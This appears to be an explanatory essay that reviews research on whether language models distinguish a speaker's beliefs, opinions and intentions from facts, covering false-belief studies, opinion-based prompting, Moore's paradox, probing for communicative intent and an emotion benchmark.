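| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| How much less likely they were to acknowledge a false "I believe" than a true one | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Loss of accuracy with "Mary believes" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at judging facts and at reporting Mary's beliefs, but hardly better at handling beliefs introduced by "I believe". If they couldn't represent a belief that conflicts with their training, they should have failed with Mary too. The writer of the bridge column is a third party, like Mary, so the table's last row is the most relevant to that case. But "Mary believes that p" states her belief outright, so a model can repeat it without interpreting anything.

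People can get this subject backwards too. The models corrected people who had only asked about their own beliefs, but Scimex's news summary, *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, reports that the models failed to correct false beliefs.

### Checking the fact instead of the belief

Someone who has just stated a belief has no obvious reason to ask whether they hold it, so a cooperative listener might assume they are asking something more sensible, such as "Am I right?" A model that answers "no" may have understood what the person believes but misunderstood the question.

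Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, found evidence for this. They tested ten open-weight models, including the 2026 model family Qwen 3.5. Many models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and in 43% of a sample of this reasoning, they checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, models answered correctly 25% of the time if they had checked it and 76% if they had not. One item attributed the First Crusade to the wrong pope and put the Holy Land under Buddhist rule. A model pointed out both errors and answered "no", though the question was whether the person supposed this.

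Nguyen and Salim then added instructions. Without any instruction, the models acknowledged 48.3% of false beliefs phrased with "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain". Telling them that their job was not fact checking raised this to 80.7%, and telling them to check facts first lowered it to 37.2%. One Qwen 3.5 model went from 33% to 96% when told not to check, so it evidently already had the ability to report such beliefs.

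Some of the answers marked wrong are defensible. The largest gap in accuracy between true and false claims, 50 percentage points, came with the phrase "I vaguely remember". Strictly speaking, nobody can remember something that never happened, so "no" is a reasonable answer. The five largest models did well when the stated confidence was 80% or lower, but their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points when it was 100%. Perhaps a declaration of certainty looks more like a claim about the world than a report of someone's state of mind.

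Newer models weren't always better. Gemma 3's largest version, from 2025, acknowledged 97% of false beliefs without being told to. Neither study covers the strongest closed models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models still fail to acknowledge a false belief when a person says "I believe".

Results are more encouraging when the belief is someone else's. In *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated where a character in a story would think an object was. GPT-5 gave a probability of nearly 100% to the place where the character wrongly thought it was, and about 0% to its real location. The older GPT-4o-mini gave the place the character had in mind only 12% to 35%. Models in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) answered 99.7% of questions about a teammate's false belief correctly. However, these questions are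 about where things are, and a model has no stake in that, while a reader might have a stake in the subject of a text, such as a bridge.

### Asking what Bob thinks

Researchers had already tried to keep a model's knowledge out of its answers by asking for someone else's opinion. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted models to answer from a passage even when it contradicted what they had learned. They replaced the correct answers in passages with wrong ones. One altered passage named Bosco instead of Lady Gaga as the headline performer at the 2017 Super Bowl. When asked who performed, GPT-3.5 still answered "Lady Gaga".

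Their *opinion-based prompt* presents the passage as something Bob said, and adds "in Bob's opinion" to the question. GPT-3.5 then answered "Bosco". To measure the effect, Zhou and colleagues used a *memorization ratio*:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gave the original answer and p_s is how often it gave the substitute from the passage. A model that always followed the passage would score 0. The test used only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory.

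| What GPT-3.5 received | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|
| Passage and question | 35.2% |
| The same, with "based on the given text" | 16.6% |
| Passage as Bob's words, question about Bob's opinion | 11.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to use the passage | 9.1% |
| The same, with worked examples that contained false facts | 3.0% |

Mentioning Bob's opinion was enough to remove about two-thirds of the memorized answers. The worked examples reduced the ratio to 7.0% without mentioning Bob. On a different task, identifying how two things in a sentence are related, mentioning his opinion barely helped (22.5% to 20.5%).

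The prompt also represents reading imperfectly, because it treats whatever Bob said as what Bob thinks. If Bob were the ironic columnist, a language model that copied his "money well spent" would give the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues were trying to make models use a passage, so they had no reason to include irony or lies.

Later researchers trained the models instead of changing the question. *Context-DPO* (2024) found that models still didn't follow passages well enough, and trains them to prefer answers that follow an altered passage over answers that follow the real facts. The training in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) also includes passages that contradict common knowledge. Neither method depends on Bob, so their results don't show whether his opinion still helps newer models.

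Answering "Bosco" doesn't show that a model has distinguished the writer's view from the facts, either, because a reader who believed that Bosco performed would give the same answer. To find out, researchers would have to ask both what the passage claims and who really performed. A model that makes the distinction should answer "Bosco" to the first question and "Lady Gaga" to the second.

### Words that the speaker doesn't stand behind

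*Assertion and Belief* tests whether models detect when a speaker isn't vouching for her words. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This sounds absurd as a sincere statement, although both halves could be true. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. The remark makes sense if a teacher has asked Robin to read the first half from a worksheet and add a comment.

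The researchers asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and models from the Gemma 4 family, whether what Robin said made sense. When she was reading aloud, the share of "yes" answers rose by an average of 53 percentage points if the models reasoned first and 40 if they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the share rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without, so most of the increase came from the difference between reading something aloud and asserting it.

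The models don't seem to have reached their answers by working out what Robin believed. The researchers asked them separately what they would say in various states of knowledge and belief, and which of those states a speaker might be in after saying a given sentence. The answers didn't match, because models attributed the paradoxical sentence to speakers in states where the models wouldn't have used it themselves. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku also named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Knowing a famous puzzle is a good way to pass this test, but it is unlikely to help with most newspaper columns, which don't resemble one so closely.

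### Finding an intention inside a model

A model can also pick up something about the writer that its reply doesn't show. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people sharing something they had made. Some wanted recognition and others wanted criticism. Kwon uses "communicative intent" to mean the response the sender hopes for, which is different from a belief the sender holds or wants to convey.

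The two messages in each pair opened differently but ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one opening the sender was proud of the birdhouse, and in the other the sender asked for blunt criticism. Kwon examined the model's internal state just before it replied.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A *probe* is a simple statistical classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, here what the sender wanted. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on an eighth, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising particular phrases. In all six models tested, the probe was right every time at its best layer. A classifier given only the words of the messages did no better than chance, at 48%.

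The replies were less reliable. When senders wanted recognition, three of the six models gave it without unwanted feedback only 57% to 65% of the time. The other three did so 82% to 93% of the time.

Kwon also tried messages that never stated what the sender wanted. Someone who says the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, while someone who is putting it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. The probe distinguished the two kinds of message with 87% to 95% accuracy. But a birthday present also sounds warmer than a portfolio, so the probe might have been detecting warmth instead.

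To separate warmth from the sender's wishes, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages of both kinds, trained the probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. A probe that had learned only to detect warmth should have scored about 50%. Kwon's probe scored 63% to 83%, depending on the model, and 75% to 80% when trained on neutral messages and tested on warm ones. So the models' internal states contain something about the sender's wishes besides warmth, though the evidence is fairly weak for the model that scored 63%.

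A successful probe shows that a model contains information but does not show that the model uses it. Kwon therefore altered one model's internal numbers while it was replying, pushing them in the learned direction for "wants recognition". Appropriate replies rose from 65% to 98%, compared with 93% when the model was given a plain instruction instead. But the same push nearly stopped two of the models from giving feedback to people who had asked for it, and in one of them the rate fell from 77% to 7%. When the contrast was between people who wanted support and people who wanted help, pushing in random directions worked about as well as using the learned one.

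The models were also small by 2026 standards, and Kwon wrote the messages. None of the messages made a claim that a model's training would contradict, so the study can't show whether models separate a writer's belief from the facts. Researchers could adapt the test for warmth to find out. They could write texts whose authors accept or reject various claims, train a probe on the true claims to detect whether the author accepts them, and test it on the false ones. If the probe had learned only whether the author is right, it would label acceptance of a false claim as rejection, and vice versa.

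### Scoring a model when people disagree

*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) relies on readers for its right answers, whereas each message in Kwon's study was written to fit a particular answer. The benchmark contains 300 invented scenes with remarks that are sarcastic, evasive or otherwise indirect. Three students read each scene and chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight.

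In one scene, a sibling who keeps skipping their turn to cook is about to go out again. The speaker says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again". One student chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy. An adjudicator preferred sadness, so that is the official answer. All three students may still have understood that the speaker was fed up with cooking.

All three students agreed on only 14% of scenes. Exactly two agreed on 54%, and each chose a different emotion on 31%. The best of seven models matched the official answer 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Chun and colleagues compare the 25% with "54% human majority agreement", but that figure is the share of scenes with a two-to-one vote and doesn't measure how often people are right.

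The students matched the official answers 61% of the time on average, but their own votes helped decide those answers. If three students chose emotions at random and an adjudicator picked one of their answers whenever all three differed, they would still score about 45%. A more informative measure is how often two students chose the same emotion for the same scene, which works out at 32% from the published counts. This isn't quite comparable with the models' scores, but it suggests the gap between people and models is much smaller than 54 against 25.

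The scoring also lowered some models' results by counting answers as wrong when the software couldn't read their format. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last with 13%, but 37% of its answers were unreadable. About 21% of its readable answers were correct.

Chun and colleagues released every student's answers, so researchers can score a model on how well it predicts the whole range of readings. If three in ten readers would take the bridge column as a joke, a good model of those readers should predict that proportion.

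Models don't readily keep several readings open when they write in ordinary prose. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreted ambiguous behaviour in stories about people such as teachers and students. They often wrote "maybe" or "possibly" but built the whole reply around one interpretation, as Claude did in 22 of 24 replies. They sided with the storyteller in 13 of 36 stories told in the first person and 7 of 36 in the third person, a difference that could be due to chance.
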